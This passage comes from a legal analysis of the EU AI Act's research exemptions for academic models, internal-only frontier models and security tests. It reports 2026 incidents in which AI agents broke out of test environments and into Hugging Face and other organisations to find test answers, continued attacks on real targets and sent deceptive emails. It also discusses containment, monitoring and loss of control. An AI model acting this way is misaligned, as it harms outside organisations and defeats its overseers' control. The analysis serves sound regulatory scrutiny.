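The second step of the argument is the most doubtful. Placing a model on the market requires a "commercial activity", and a doctoral student who posts a model doesn't seem to be engaged in one. The Commission's guide to EU product law calls for a case-by-case judgement based on how regularly someone supplies products, what kind of supplier they are and what they intend. Non-profit organisations can be engaged in commercial activity, but occasional supplies by charities and hobbyists don't count as commercial.

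Wernick and Meding reply that the word "commercial" must be broad enough to include professional activity. Otherwise, they argue, the Act would not cover public bodies, even though it is partly about how they treat people. This isn't very persuasive, because a police force or hospital that builds AI for its own use puts it into service, and the definition of that term does not mention commerce. The Act can therefore cover public bodies without treating every academic upload as commercial. The argument is stronger for a researcher at a company, whose employer is clearly in business. Wernick and Meding fear that if such a researcher publishes, the whole project could come under the Act before the company has decided whether to sell anything.

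They also consider the objection that the Act is product-safety law and research isn't a finished product. They answer that the Act protects fundamental rights as well as safety, and that an AI system which keeps adapting may never be finished. They agree that some AI is too dangerous to release freely, even for science, but they think restricting publication would need rules written for research, not the high-risk duties, which were meant for manufacturers.

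For now, they suggest that researchers could publish only the weights, since the high-risk duties apply to systems. Researchers could also state that the intended purpose is scientific research, or use a licence that forbids risky uses. Each precaution has weaknesses. For example, a general-purpose model with a research-only licence would no longer count as open source, so its developers would lose the partial exemption for open-source models.

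Wernick and Meding want the EU to amend the Act or issue an authoritative interpretation. It should explain:

- how models differ from systems;
- when academic publishing triggers duties;
- whether disclaimers and research-only licences are valid;
- how the exemptions apply to banned AI, high-risk AI and general-purpose models.

When research institutions do have to comply, they should get the same concessions as small companies. The 2026 amendments extended simplified technical documentation to somewhat larger companies, but not to universities.

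The dispute is also less urgent than the fines suggest. According to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, the high-risk rules start to apply in December 2027, or August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The original bans have applied since February 2025, the rules for general-purpose models since August 2025, and the bans added by the 2026 amendments since 2 December 2026. Wernick and Meding put the chance that the Act will influence research at over 50%, based on what happened with data-protection law. This is a rough guess, but the Act could well affect cautious university lawyers before the duties apply.

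### Can companies hide behind research?

Other scholars worry that the exemptions are too wide. Colonna raised this concern in *The AI Act's Research Exemption: A Mechanism for Regulatory Arbitrage?* (2023), before the EU adopted the final text. Regulatory arbitrage means arranging one's activities to fall under the lightest available rules. *Red Teaming AI Policy* (Yew, Marino and Venkatasubramanian, 2025) takes up Colonna's point that the scientific-use exemption doesn't clearly exclude commercial research. Colonna also thought it would be "inequitable" for organisations to claim the exemption while keeping their results secret, given the EU's support for open science.

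Yew and colleagues describe how a company might exploit the research exemption without breaking the law. It moves work aimed at the market into a research division, where the work is exempt. The promise of creative research attracts scientists who might otherwise have joined a start-up or university. The company patents what they discover, and publishes little or leaves out the code that others would need. Once its competitors have fallen behind, it turns the research into a product and starts complying with the Act. Until then, it avoids the cost of compliance, which is up to €400,000 for some systems according to one estimate they cite.

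In another scenario, the same team does research and product work, and a dataset or model from an exempt project ends up in a product the company sells, without anyone having planned it. Managers know this is likely but don't check carefully.

These are hypotheses, and Yew and colleagues say they have found little documented avoidance of the Act so far. Their precedents come from other fields. Japan, for example, killed about 330 whales a year under a scientific research exemption in international whaling rules. In the United States, several defendants in patent cases tried to pass off commercial work as experiments, but the courts rejected the argument.

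The whaling example shows how far somebody can stretch the word "research". Regulating whale meat doesn't help a whale that died during the research, but the AI Act still applies when a company releases a product, whatever the company called the work beforehand. The company in the first story has therefore only delayed its compliance, and companies would collect patents and scientists even without an exemption. The second story is more worrying, because a company may not be able to trace where its data came from by the time the duties apply.

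Meszaros and colleagues describe other ways developers might try to get around the Act. A developer could split a diagnostic tool into three systems, get approval to test one of them on patients, and quietly feed the results to the other two in the laboratory. Or a Belgian company could train a model on data it collected at home and pay an Indian company to test it on patients in India. Meszaros and colleagues doubt that either would work, because the Act covers foreign AI that affects people in the EU. That seems right for the split system, but it is less reassuring for the Indian patients because they are outside the EU.

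The two complaints are compatible, because both exemptions depend heavily on whether AI leaves the organisation that made it. A university that shares its model so that others can check it may lose its protection, while a company that keeps its model private stays protected for longer. This is odd for a law meant to respect the freedom of science, and Colonna's idea of tying the exemption to openness would instead favour researchers who share their work. But that rule would have to distinguish between publishing findings and publishing a model, because otherwise researchers could lose the exemption by publishing what they had to publish to qualify for it.

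### Cases A and B

The doctoral student in Case A is clearly exempt while training the model. Publishing the weights probably changes little, because the model is too small to count as general-purpose and the high-risk duties don't apply to a model on its own. Most of the dispute about publication therefore doesn't affect this student.

Whether an exemption applies would matter if the student added a web page where the model marked school essays, since AI that evaluates students is high-risk. Lawyers would then disagree about whether a student's free demonstration is a commercial activity, and whether AI released purely for research can keep the scientific-use exemption. Meszaros and colleagues assume that it can, but Wernick and Meding think it can't. The student's better argument is that there was no commercial activity, because a single free upload by somebody with nothing to sell resembles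 a hobby more than a business.

If a company later turned the student's system into a high-risk product, the company would become its provider and take over the duties. The student might have to give the company documents and technical help, but could avoid this by stating clearly at the start that nobody may make the system high-risk.

Neither exemption covers the biologist in Case B, because the developer didn't build the frontier model specifically for science and the model is already on the market. This makes almost no difference to the biologist. The duties on general-purpose models fall on the developer, whatever its customers do. Protein design isn't on the Act's list of high-risk uses, so the university's main duty is to help its staff learn to use AI competently. Other laws govern whether the biologist may make a dangerous protein.

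Lawyers might disagree about whether the exemption applies if the biologist retrained the model on protein data and used the new version only in the laboratory. The biologist developed that version specifically for science, but most of its abilities come from a model that somebody else developed for general use. A court could reasonably exempt the biologist's version and leave the original developer's duties unchanged. The Act doesn't specify how much a scientist has to change a commercial model before it counts as a scientific one.

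## Does the exemption cover models a company uses only internally?

The exemption probably doesn't cover internal-only models in most cases, but the wording of the EU AI Act doesn't settle the question and no court has ruled on it. Internal use is the hardest case for a research exemption because the model may be the most capable in existence and its main use may be research.

In a May 2026 report that Pistillo cites, the non-profit METR, which tests frontier models, estimated that companies' best internal models were on average about two months ahead of the best public ones. Staff can spend that time using the internal model to build its successor. If a company's duties began only at release, they would start after much of this work was over.

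The question became urgent in July 2026, when OpenAI's models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Andrš (2026) notes in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* that, according to OpenAI's technical report, a research model used only internally had the largest confirmed role. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reports that the EU is investigating OpenAI and Anthropic, and that it is unclear whether the Act covers models that escape from testing. In Case C, by contrast, the model stays on the company's computers and does what the company wants, and the question is whether the company has any duties while using it this way.

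### How own use can bring a system under the Act

California's SB 53 mentions internal use explicitly. The AI Act doesn't, so Pistillo has to build the argument for coverage out of definitions. The most direct version goes like this:

- The Act applies to any provider that puts an AI system into service in the EU, wherever the provider is based.
- Putting a system into service includes supplying it for the provider's "own use in the Union" for its intended purpose.
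- The Act doesn't define "supply", but in other EU product laws it means making something available.
- The provider chooses the intended purpose. If it means the system for its own engineers, that is the purpose.
- The definition of an AI system doesn't depend on whether the users are staff or customers.

So a company that gives its engineers in Paris a coding agent built on an unreleased model has put a system into service. The definition has no exception for AI developers. The company could reply that "own use" was meant for bodies like hospitals, which build tools to run their own operations, but a coding agent is such a tool too.

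The Act also covers "deployers", meaning anybody in the EU who uses an AI system under their own authority, for any purpose. It applies to companies outside the EU too, if somebody uses their system's output in the EU. Pistillo gives the example of a company that runs an automated research system abroad and shares the results with its European staff, who use them.

A more ambitious argument is that internal use counts as placing a system on the market. The Commission's guide to EU product law describes commercial activity as supplying goods in a "business related context", and the EU's deforestation law includes use in a trader's own business. On that basis, a company could place a system on the market by supplying it to itself. Pistillo doubts this, because it is far from the ordinary meaning of the words and would leave little difference between placing on the market and putting into service.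 These doubts seem right, since legislators had no reason to define two events if one of them covered nearly everything.

All these arguments depend on some connection to Europe. A company in San Francisco could block its European staff from using the model and keep the results in the United States. If it then sold a successor in the EU that contained code written by the older model, a regulator could argue that Europeans were using the older model's output, since Recital 12 lists "content" as a kind of output. That argument is strained, especially as the Act would by then apply to the successor directly.

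### Why the model is harder to reach than the system

Applying the Act to the system would change little in Case C. The Act's heaviest duties on systems apply to listed uses such as hiring, and AI research isn't on the list. The duties that matter most here, to assess and reduce systemic risk, fall on providers of the most capable general-purpose models. The Act mentions only placing those models on the market, not putting them into service, a term that the wording of Article 2 applies only to systems.

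The definition of a general-purpose model in Article 3(63) also helps the company, because it excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before release. This exclusion might cover only unfinished prototypes that researchers are studying, or it might also cover finished models that they use as tools. If it does cover finished models, the model in Case C isn't legally a general-purpose model, however capable it is. Recital 97 suggests a narrower exclusion, for models whose "sole purpose" before release is research, development and prototyping, which would not cover a model that also screened job applicants.

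Pistillo's main reply also comes from recital 97, under which a model should count as placed on the market when its provider builds it into its own system and puts that system into service. *Taking the EU AI Act to Practice*, a commentary by the law firm Bird & Bird, calls this a "rather hidden but significant legal fiction". The firm's example is a company that sells the finished system, but the recital also mentions systems put into service, which would include internal ones if a company's own use counts as putting a system into service.

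A model can't do much research on its own. To run experiments, it needs computing power, access to the company's code and permission to act, and adding these turns it into a system. For example, Google DeepMind built a coding agent called AlphaEvolve from its Gemini models. The company says the agent improved the company's data centres, chip design and AI training, including the training of the models inside AlphaEvolve. If companies build most of their useful internal models into systems like this, the legal fiction covers most of those models.

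Pistillo adds that the alternative would be perverse, because the Act would cover a narrow, fairly weak AI tool used in-house but could leave out the most capable models. This is a good reason for legislators to close the gap, but weaker evidence that they already have. Apollo Research's *Internal Deployment of AI Models and Systems in the EU AI Act* (2025), a summary of Pistillo's first version, acknowledged that "some uncertainties remain" about general-purpose models in particular.

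The company's best argument rests on the next sentence of the same recital, which Pistillo quotes only in a footnote. In the text on *AI Act Documents*, an online copy of the law, the duties on models "should in any case not apply" to a provider's own model if the provider uses it for purely internal processes that are not essential for providing a product or service to third parties, and if this use does not affect people's rights. The words "in any case" suggest that this sentence overrides the legal fiction.

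According to the European Commission, the duties apply to a model used in an internal process if that process is essential for a product or service, or affects the rights of people in the EU. Bird & Bird report that the Commission's guidelines list such internal use as a way of placing a model on the market, alongside offering it for download or through a cloud service.

Some cases are easy under this test. Elon Musk has written that the AI model Grok will read every post and watch every video on the social network X, over 100 million a day, to choose what to show people. The service would depend on the model even if users never used the model directly. A model that only summarises the company's own meetings is probably at the other extreme.

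Pistillo argues that recital 109 can't override an article. A company could make the same objection to the legal fiction in recital 97, because Article 3 defines placing on the market without mentioning models inside internal systems. Pistillo cites a judgment of the EU's Court of Justice that a recital can help to interpret a rule. That is fair, but it also helps the company, because recital 97 contains the exclusion for purely internal processes too.

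### Could automated AI research count as science?

Even if internal use normally brings a model under the Act, the company could still try to use one of the two research exemptions.

The development-phase exemption covers work on a model, but not work that staff do with it. Pistillo relies on this distinction, which helps in Case C because there are two models. The successor is still in development, so work on it is exempt. The older model is already in use, so the exemption no longer covers it, even though it is used to help develop something else. Kwon and Casper also think the exemption may end when internal use begins.

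It can be hard to say when that happens. Engineers may start using a model while others are still training it, and a trial with a few users can grow to include a whole department without anyone announcing a launch. But a model that has finished training and that staff use every day is well past that point.

The scientific-use exemption would help the company more because it still applies once the model is in use. But it doesn't cover "product-oriented" research, which Pistillo takes to mean work on improving a company's models, products or training methods, such as a technique that fixes weaknesses in current systems.

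Scientific research would be work that is not aimed at a product. For example, OpenAI trained models with an outdated design and forced most of their weights to zero, so that researchers could more easily trace what happens inside. Google DeepMind and the Howard Hughes Medical Institute also built a model that simulates a fruit fly walking and flying, to study how a fly's brain and body produce behaviour.

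Some automated AI research could meet this standard. Suppose a company trained a system only to investigate why models deceive people, kept it in a secure laboratory and never used it for anything else. That system would have a good claim to the exemption. The model in Case C doesn't have one, because its task is to build the company's next model. Kwon and Casper likewise think that using AI to speed up commercial model development shouldn't qualify.

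The company could argue that EU data-protection law uses a broader idea of science. A recital of the General Data Protection Regulation includes "technological development" and privately funded research, which seems to describe what an AI company does. But recital 25 of the AI Act contrasts science with product-oriented research, and that contrast would mean little if all product development were science. The company would also have to show that it developed the model specifically for research, which is difficult if it trained a general-purpose model and then gave it to the research department.

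A cleverer argument relies on the exemption covering "AI systems or AI models". Pistillo leaves open whether a system made only for science can be exempt when the model inside it was made for general use. If it can, a company could build research software around its frontier model and claim that the whole system was scientific. The company would still have to use that system only for science. But if courts accepted the argument, the requirement to develop AI specifically for research would barely limit the exemption, because writing software around a model is much easier than training one.

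Pistillo also says that "scientific research and development" in the exemption may mean only research in other fields, such as the study of proteins or galaxies, and not AI research. This reading would defeat the company's argument, but it would also hurt safety researchers. A team that built a deceptive model and kept it for years of experiments might have to argue that the model was in development the whole time.

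### Case C under each reading

The result in Case C depends on which of these interpretations a court accepts:

| Interpretation | Is the model covered before release? |
|---|---|
| Development lasts until release | No, however long staff use it |
| Own use counts, but courts give recital 97 no weight | Probably not, although the system around it is |
| Recital 97 treats internal models as placed on the market | Yes, once staff in the EU use a system built on it |
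| Recital 97 also excludes purely internal processes | Only if the work is essential for a product or service, or affects people's rights |
| All AI research is scientific | No, if the company made the model only for research and uses it for nothing else |

The best interpretation seems to be the one that gives effect to both sentences of recital 97, and it also fits the Commission's guidelines. Under that interpretation, a court would have to decide whether building the successor is "essential for providing a product or a service".

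The company would argue that it isn't. Customers use the current products, which would keep working without the internal model. The successor doesn't exist yet, so the company isn't providing it to anyone.

A regulator would answer that the company is relying on the internal model to make a successor it intends to sell. Kwon and Casper cite Dario Amodei's statement that AI generates about 90% of Anthropic's internal code. It is hard to describe this help as optional if a company would struggle to produce its next model without it.

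The regulator's argument is stronger if the same model also maintains software that customers already use, which is probably common because a company has little reason not to use its best coding model on its products. The company has a better case if a separate team uses the model only to explore ideas that may never lead to a product. The law would then treat two equally capable models differently because their companies divided up work differently, and regulators would need to know a lot about that work to apply the test.

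### What the Code of Practice asks about internal use

The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, sets out how companies that sign it will meet the Act's duties. It applies only to models that the Act already covers, so it can't decide whether an internal model is one of them. But its chapter on safety and security, as Pistillo and Kwon and Casper describe it, clearly treats internal use as a possible source of risk. A company that signs has to:

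- assess and reduce systemic risks throughout a model's life, including during development before release;
- continue to develop or use the model only if it finds those risks acceptable;
- consider the ability to automate AI research as a source of systemic risk;
- describe how it has used the model, including to develop, oversee or evaluate other models;
- describe how it plans to develop the model over the next six months, including with the help of other AI;
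- report serious incidents at any stage.

The company sets its own levels of risk and decides which are acceptable. Kwon and Casper worry that companies could describe internal use as safer than public use and apply weaker safeguards to it. A company must also update its report on a model if the model's capabilities change materially, for example because it gains new tools, but the company itself judges whether a change is material.

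A company describes how it has used and will develop a model in a detailed document called a Model Report, which is due when the company places the model on the market. Regulators can therefore learn about a model's internal use if the company later releases it. If the company never does, Kwon and Casper say that regulators mainly receive a "high-level description" of the company's safety procedures, without details of what the model can do.

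This doesn't quite fit their view of recital 97. They accept that most working internal models count as placed on the market once they are part of a system, so those models should require a Model Report too. The gap exists only if the Code uses a narrower meaning of "placing on the market", or if companies act as though it does. Companies have an obvious reason to do so, since a detailed report on an unreleased model would reveal some of their most valuable information.

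### Why other laws have similar gaps

Kwon and Casper compared the Act and the Code with the laws in California and New York and with the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a bill two US senators introduced in September 2025. They found three kinds of gap, including uncertainty about scope. The bill, for instance, defines "deploy" as giving access to somebody outside the developer's custody. Developers of advanced AI would have to hand over information on request even if they kept a model in-house, but the bill's ban on deploying without complying would not affect a company that never deployed.

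Another gap comes from rules that assume a product stays the same between assessments. Companies release stable versions because customers complain if a product keeps changing, but they don't have to do this for their own staff. Kwon and Casper imagine a system that passes an assessment in January and then gets new training, tools and tasks every day through February. By March it may be much more capable, although no single change was big enough to require another assessment. Staff may also have made several copies and adapted each to a different job.

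Regulators also lack information about internal models. When a company releases a model, users complain about it, researchers test it and journalists write about it, but none of this happens with an internal model. The American bill would let officials demand a model's code, training data and weights, but they would first have to know which company to ask. Kwon and Casper call this circular, because regulators need information to show that a model is under their authority, and they need that authority to get the information. Nuclear regulators avoid the problem by placing inspectors at the plants.

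According to Kwon and Casper, these gaps persist partly because one system can do ordinary work and research at the same time. A broad exemption is easy to abuse, but a narrow one burdens real experiments. Companies also have legitimate secrets that could leak from a regulator's files. Competition encourages them to use new models quickly, but protecting those models from theft may require isolated computers, staff vetting and other measures that slow work down.

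### What could close the gaps

Kwon and Casper compare several remedies without recommending one. Legislators could make duties depend on what a system does inside the company, so that they begin when the company relies on it for important work, gives it access to sensitive infrastructure or runs it with reduced safeguards. This would probably cover Case C whether or not the company called the work research. But a regulator would struggle to check what staff used the system for.

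A limit on how much computation a company may use to run a model before the company's duties begin would be easier to check, and would restrict how much work it could do with the model before meeting security rules. But computation is a poor measure of danger. A large, well-contained experiment might exceed the limit, while a model with access to the wrong server could do serious damage in a few minutes.

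A law could deal with a system that keeps changing by requiring a new assessment when tests reveal a dangerous ability, staff give the system a new high-stakes task, or incidents start to form a pattern. It could also require companies to record every modification and let inspectors see the records. These measures would track changes to the system more closely than an annual review, but companies might train models to pass the tests, and governments would need inspectors who could understand the records.

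Confidential reports would help regulators get the information they lack, particularly if the reports included the test results behind a company's conclusions. Kwon and Casper point to banking, nuclear power and medicine as industries where regulators already handle commercial secrets. They also consider fines that rise with revenue, personal liability for executives who knowingly mislead regulators, and a ban on releasing models until the company's internal use complies. The release ban would put pressure on a company that needed to launch a product, but much less on one that could profit from using its best model only internally. Each penalty depends on somebody discovering the violation, so Kwon and Casper consider protection for whistleblowers essential.

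They suggest that the simplest principle is to apply the same safety and security requirements to comparable internal and external systems, and say this needn't create new burdens. That is too optimistic. Some requirements, such as protecting the weights from theft, transfer easily, but requiring a "helpful-only" research model to refuse dangerous requests would defeat its purpose. The law would have to control who can use the model and what it can access instead.

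## Does the exemption cover a test that harms outsiders?

The development-phase exemption probably covers such a test if the model was unreleased, but probably not if the company was already selling it. The exemption ends when a model is put on the market, and losing control of a model doesn't count as putting it on the market. In the summer of 2026, three companies disclosed that models had broken into other organisations' computers during security tests. At least one of those models was already on sale.

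### What happened in 2026

All three companies were running hacking tests like the one in Case D. OpenAI and Anthropic had switched off some of the safeguards included in the versions customers use.

OpenAI (2026) announced on 21 July that its models had escaped an isolated test environment and broken into Hugging Face to look for the answers to the test. OpenAI's later technical report dates the breach to 11–13 July. An internal-only research prototype caused most of the damage, but agents using a second model, GPT-5.6 Sol, also ran code on a Hugging Face server and copied a small amount of private data.

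OpenAI had some warning. In late May, an internal team saw agents using the internet when they weren't supposed to. On 27 June, a monitoring tool flagged suspicious activity. Staff traced it to the hacking evaluation but decided the evaluation could continue. On 5 July, the company found that agents had taken over a piece of software in its research environment. It took the software offline, added protections and restarted its hacking tests two days later.

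The news led Anthropic to check 141,006 of its own test runs. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that three of the company's models had gained unauthorised access to three organisations, in incidents going back to April. None of the models had escaped; the test machines had internet access because Anthropic and Irregular, a company that runs evaluations for it, had misunderstood each other about the set-up. The instructions had told the models they had no internet access.

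The models mostly mistook the real computers for part of the exercise. Opus 4.7 continued its attack after recognising that its target was real, while an unreleased research model stopped when it realised this. Neither of the two organisations that Anthropic managed to reach had noticed anything.

Meta's case was similar to Anthropic's. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*, reports that Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 broke into another company's systems and made unauthorised changes. Irregular, again the evaluator, said a misconfiguration caused the incident and that it was "not a sandbox escape".

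Nolan also describes a test in which the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, deliberately gave Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol access to the internet and turned off key safeguards. The models then took 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations, such as sending deceptive emails.

### What the Commission has done

The AI Office, the part of the European Commission that enforces the rules on general-purpose models, gained its main powers on 2 August 2026, about three weeks after the Hugging Face breach. According to the Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, the office can now demand information or access to a model, order a company to reduce a risk, and have a model restricted or withdrawn from the market. It can also fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover.

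The companies' duties had applied since August 2025, but OpenAI could argue that a fine for the July breach would be retroactive. The Commission might reply that the duties were already binding, or rely on any failures that continued into August.

The Commission first used these powers in late August. Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (2026) reports that the Commission asked some developers of the most advanced models how they stop people or other AI systems from stealing a model. It also asked what access they give outside evaluators, how they follow up on the evaluators' advice, and how they monitor models after release. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, didn't name the companies.

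On 14 October, Euronews reported that OpenAI and Anthropic had received requests for information. Both companies had already handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office considered these insufficient. *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Virkkunen had explained five days earlier that the Commission asked about security in its first requests, including whether companies run models in environments the models can't break out of.

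The other topics, external evaluation and monitoring, match those from August, so some of the October reports may describe the same requests. But Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, reports that the Commission sent requests in October for more detail about the breaches, including whether they had affected any EU-based organisations.

Bloomberg reported on 4 December that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of both companies. Stanciuc writes that the investigations could open in December or be delayed until January. A Commission spokesperson confirmed only that the Commission had sent requests for information and was assessing the replies.

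### Is an escape a release?

Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, told Euronews that the Act "very clearly doesn't apply" to development and testing. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026) quotes more of the interview, in which Scannell adds that it would be "a bit of a stretch" to say that an agent had been put into service because it escaped during development.

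Scannell is right about the escape. "Placing on the market" and "putting into service" both require somebody to supply the AI, and OpenAI didn't supply its prototype to Hugging Face. "Putting into service" also requires that the AI be supplied for its intended purpose, and nobody intended the prototype to attack outsiders.

But the exemption covers testing only before a model's release, and GPT-5.6 Sol was already out. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) announced a limited preview on 26 June. The model was generally available through ChatGPT and to developers by 10 July (Tarre, 2026, *OpenAI launches GPT-5.6 models with new coding push*), the day before the breach of Hugging Face's systems began. If the launch included the EU, OpenAI could no longer use the exemption for tests of Sol. Euronews reported the dispute as though none of the models had reached the EU market, but that seems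 to be true only of the prototype.

OpenAI could reply that it was testing a different version from the one on sale, with fewer safeguards and without the separate programs that block dangerous requests. That argument wouldn't be very convincing if the underlying weights were the same, since removing a filter from around a model doesn't create a new model. The same question arises for Anthropic's Opus 4.7 and Mythos 5, and the answer depends on whether each model was tested before or after its release.

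Another argument against the exemption is that a test that escapes the laboratory becomes testing "in real world conditions", which the exemption doesn't cover. This doesn't fit well, because such testing has to try out a system for its intended purpose. OpenAI wanted to measure how well its models could hack, and it meant the test to stay in the laboratory. The British institute deliberately allowed internet access in its tests, but they didn't try out anything the models were sold to do either.

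### Does harm in the EU make a difference?

An anonymous Commission official told Euronews that the Commission won't enforce the Act during testing, but that the Act becomes enforceable if a model escapes "and then it has an impact on the EU market". The official thought this had happened with Hugging Face, which operates worldwide. Euronews noted that the OpenAI incident had also affected customers in the EU.

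This policy may be sensible, but it is hard to find in the Act's text. The Act applies when somebody supplies AI in the EU, uses it there or uses its output there. Hugging Face's European customers didn't use anything the agents produced. The official's phrase resembles part of the Act's definition of systemic risk, which mentions a significant impact on the EU market. But that definition describes the risks a provider has to deal with once the Act covers its model, and doesn't determine which models the Act covers.

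The official could also argue that the exemption is for testing, and that breaking into somebody else's server isn't testing, whatever the agents were trying to achieve. That argument might end the exemption, but the Commission would still need to show that OpenAI had broken a specific duty, and the main duties apply to providers of models that are on the market.

According to Euronews, the Commission compares these incidents to a virus escaping from a laboratory. The comparison supports a stricter rule, because laws on dangerous pathogens require containment from the start. Under the official's interpretation, a company would have no enforceable duty to contain a test until containment had failed, though the threat of a fine might still encourage it to be careful.

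### Was it a failure of risk assessment?

Bloomberg's sources suggested a different argument, that the incidents count as a failure to assess risk during internal research. The violation would then be the careless preparation, and the break-in would be evidence of it.

This argument has more support in the text. Article 55 of the Act requires providers of models with systemic risk to assess and reduce the risks that may come from "the development, the placing on the market, or the use" of such models. It also requires adversarial testing, which means trying to provoke dangerous behaviour. A hacking test of GPT-5.6 Sol after its release therefore looks more like part of OpenAI's compliance with the Act than exempt research, and the Commission can reasonably ask whether OpenAI ran it safely.

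Article 55 is harder to apply to the prototype. It mentions development, but the Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research before release. OpenAI could therefore argue that "development" means further work on a released model, or earlier work on a model that has since been released.

At least one of the Act's duties can begin before a model is released. According to the European Commission, a company has to report a model in the most advanced class once it knows it is developing one. The EU AI Act Newsletter summarises an argument that the Act covers risks from hacking ability throughout a model's life, including its initial training, if the company plans to release the model in the EU. Even under that reading, the Act wouldn't cover OpenAI's prototype, because the company never intended to release it.

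The Commission could also say that the prototype was a version of a model already on the market, because its guidelines treat everything a provider develops from one large initial training run as a single model. This argument works only if the prototype and Sol came from the same run.

The simplest way for a duty attached to a released model to affect an unreleased one is through a shared testing environment. Agents running on both of OpenAI's models took part in the same kind of evaluation and exchanged messages through the same internal software. If OpenAI had to make that environment secure enough for Sol, the prototype would have faced the same barriers. The Commission would have to show that Sol's own tests were unsafe, but not that the Act covered the prototype. OpenAI would presumably answer that the prototype caused most of the harm.

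The companies could also dispute whether the risk was systemic, since the known victims were a few organisations. But Article 55 covers possible risks, so the Commission doesn't have to wait for a disaster. The EU's Code of Practice lists hacking and loss of control over a model as systemic risks. The Commission also called a special meeting of its expert panel on 9 October to discuss loss-of-control incidents, according to the European Commission's *AI scientific panel*.

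If Article 55 does apply, a breach may be easier to prove for Anthropic's misconfigured tests than for the escape of OpenAI's models, even though the escape is more alarming. OpenAI's models used a previously unknown flaw, and a company can't be expected to foresee every such flaw. Anthropic acknowledges that properly checking the internet connections before the tests would have helped reveal its problem sooner. The earlier warnings are the main weakness in OpenAI's position. By 7 July it knew that agents had taken over part of the research environment, and it restarted the tests anyway.

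The Commission can also compare what OpenAI and Anthropic do with what they promised by signing the Code. *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) reports that Meta hasn't signed it.

### Case D under each reading

Case D involves an unreleased model, but it matters whether the company also has an advanced model on the EU market. The table adds a released model for comparison.

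| What happens | Testing is exempt | Harm in the EU triggers the Act | Failure of risk assessment |
|---|---|---|---|
| An unreleased model stays inside the test | Not covered | Not enforced | Possibly covered, if the company already sells an advanced model |
| An unreleased model harms outsiders, and the company sells no advanced model | Not covered | Covered if it affects the EU market | Not covered |
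| An unreleased model harms outsiders, and the company already sells an advanced model | Not covered | Covered if it affects the EU market | Arguable, especially if the company tests both models in the same place |
| A released model harms outsiders | The exemption has ended | Covered if it affects the EU market | Covered |

The best reading of the text seems to combine the first and last columns. The exemption protects testing of an unreleased model, even if the test goes wrong, but a company that already sells an advanced model has to manage the risks of testing that one.

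This gives a strange result in Case D. A large company with products in Europe might be held responsible for a badly contained test, while a new company with an equally dangerous model and no products would not, even though the victims would have suffered the same harm. Scannell told Euronews that the Act's drafters hadn't foreseen agents escaping during tests, and this is probably the best explanation for the gap.

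The Commission's powers are also better suited to products than to experiments. Ordering a company to withdraw a prototype from the market achieves nothing if the company never put it there. OpenAI had in any case stopped using its prototype by 25 July and locked away the weights.

### Laws that apply whatever the purpose

A company exempt from the AI Act can still be liable under other laws. Data-protection law, for example, applies if the agents copy personal data. The EU also requires member states to make it a crime to break into computer systems without permission, and there is no general exception for researchers.

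Computer-crime law is hard to apply here because it often depends on intent. The EU's rules cover intentional access, and California's statute mostly covers people who act "knowingly". Bot Mutiny reports that a legal non-profit has sued OpenAI in San Francisco, alleging that the Hugging Face breach violated the California law. OpenAI calls the suit "completely without merit".

OpenAI describes its agents' actions as unintended, and no employee told them to attack Hugging Face. The plaintiff would have an easier case if a court treated the agents' actions as the company's own, or decided that continuing the tests after the warnings was enough, but neither is certain. Anthropic might have a stronger defence, because it believed its models had no internet access.

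Negligence law doesn't require intent. An organisation that loses money because of a break-in could argue that the developer failed to take reasonable care, and the developer's scientific motives wouldn't be a defence. But the victim has to discover the break-in and trace it to the developer. The organisations that Anthropic contacted hadn't detected anything, so without Anthropic's review they might never have known whom to sue.

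A duty to report such incidents would help, but lawmakers can exempt testing from that duty too. Two members of the US Congress introduced the AI Kill Switch Act on 23 July and cited the Hugging Face breach as an example of the danger. According to *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, the bill would require companies to report certain serious events only if they occur outside "red-teaming or other structured testing". OpenAI could argue that the breach was part of a structured test, and a regulator could argue that the test ended when the agents got out.

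## Where do other laws draw the line?

American laws on frontier models mostly cover a company's in-house use of its model. China's rules on generative AI don't, and the Council of Europe's AI treaty is open to interpretation on this point. Few of these regimes have a general research exemption, but most exclude some research in another way, such as through a revenue threshold or a definition limited to services offered to the public. Useful points of comparison are what triggers the duties, who is exempt, and whether a company has any duties if it never releases its model.

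### California names internal use

SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026, according to the law firm Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025). The enacted text, in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), has two tiers. The lower tier covers every "frontier developer", meaning anyone who has trained, or "initiated the training of", a model using more than 10^26 operations.

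A developer therefore comes under the law months before it has a model to release, but has little to do at that stage. Its main duties are to publish a transparency report when it deploys a new model, report critical safety incidents, and avoid materially false statements about catastrophic risk.

The heavier duties apply to a "large frontier developer", whose revenue, counted together with its affiliates', exceeded $500 million in the previous calendar year. It must publish and follow a "frontier AI framework", which describes how it manages catastrophic risk. Several of the required topics concern models that nobody outside the company may have used:

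- how the company reviews its risk assessments when deciding whether to deploy a model "or use it extensively internally";
- how it protects unreleased weights from theft or tampering, including by its own staff;
- how it manages catastrophic risk "resulting from the internal use of its frontier models", including the risk that a model gets round the company's oversight.

This settles most of Case C. A company of that size must address its internal model in the framework, even if it calls the work research. The definition of catastrophic risk includes risk from a model's "development, storage, use, or deployment", so nobody has to decide when development ended and use began. Much of the argument about the EU's rules is about that distinction.

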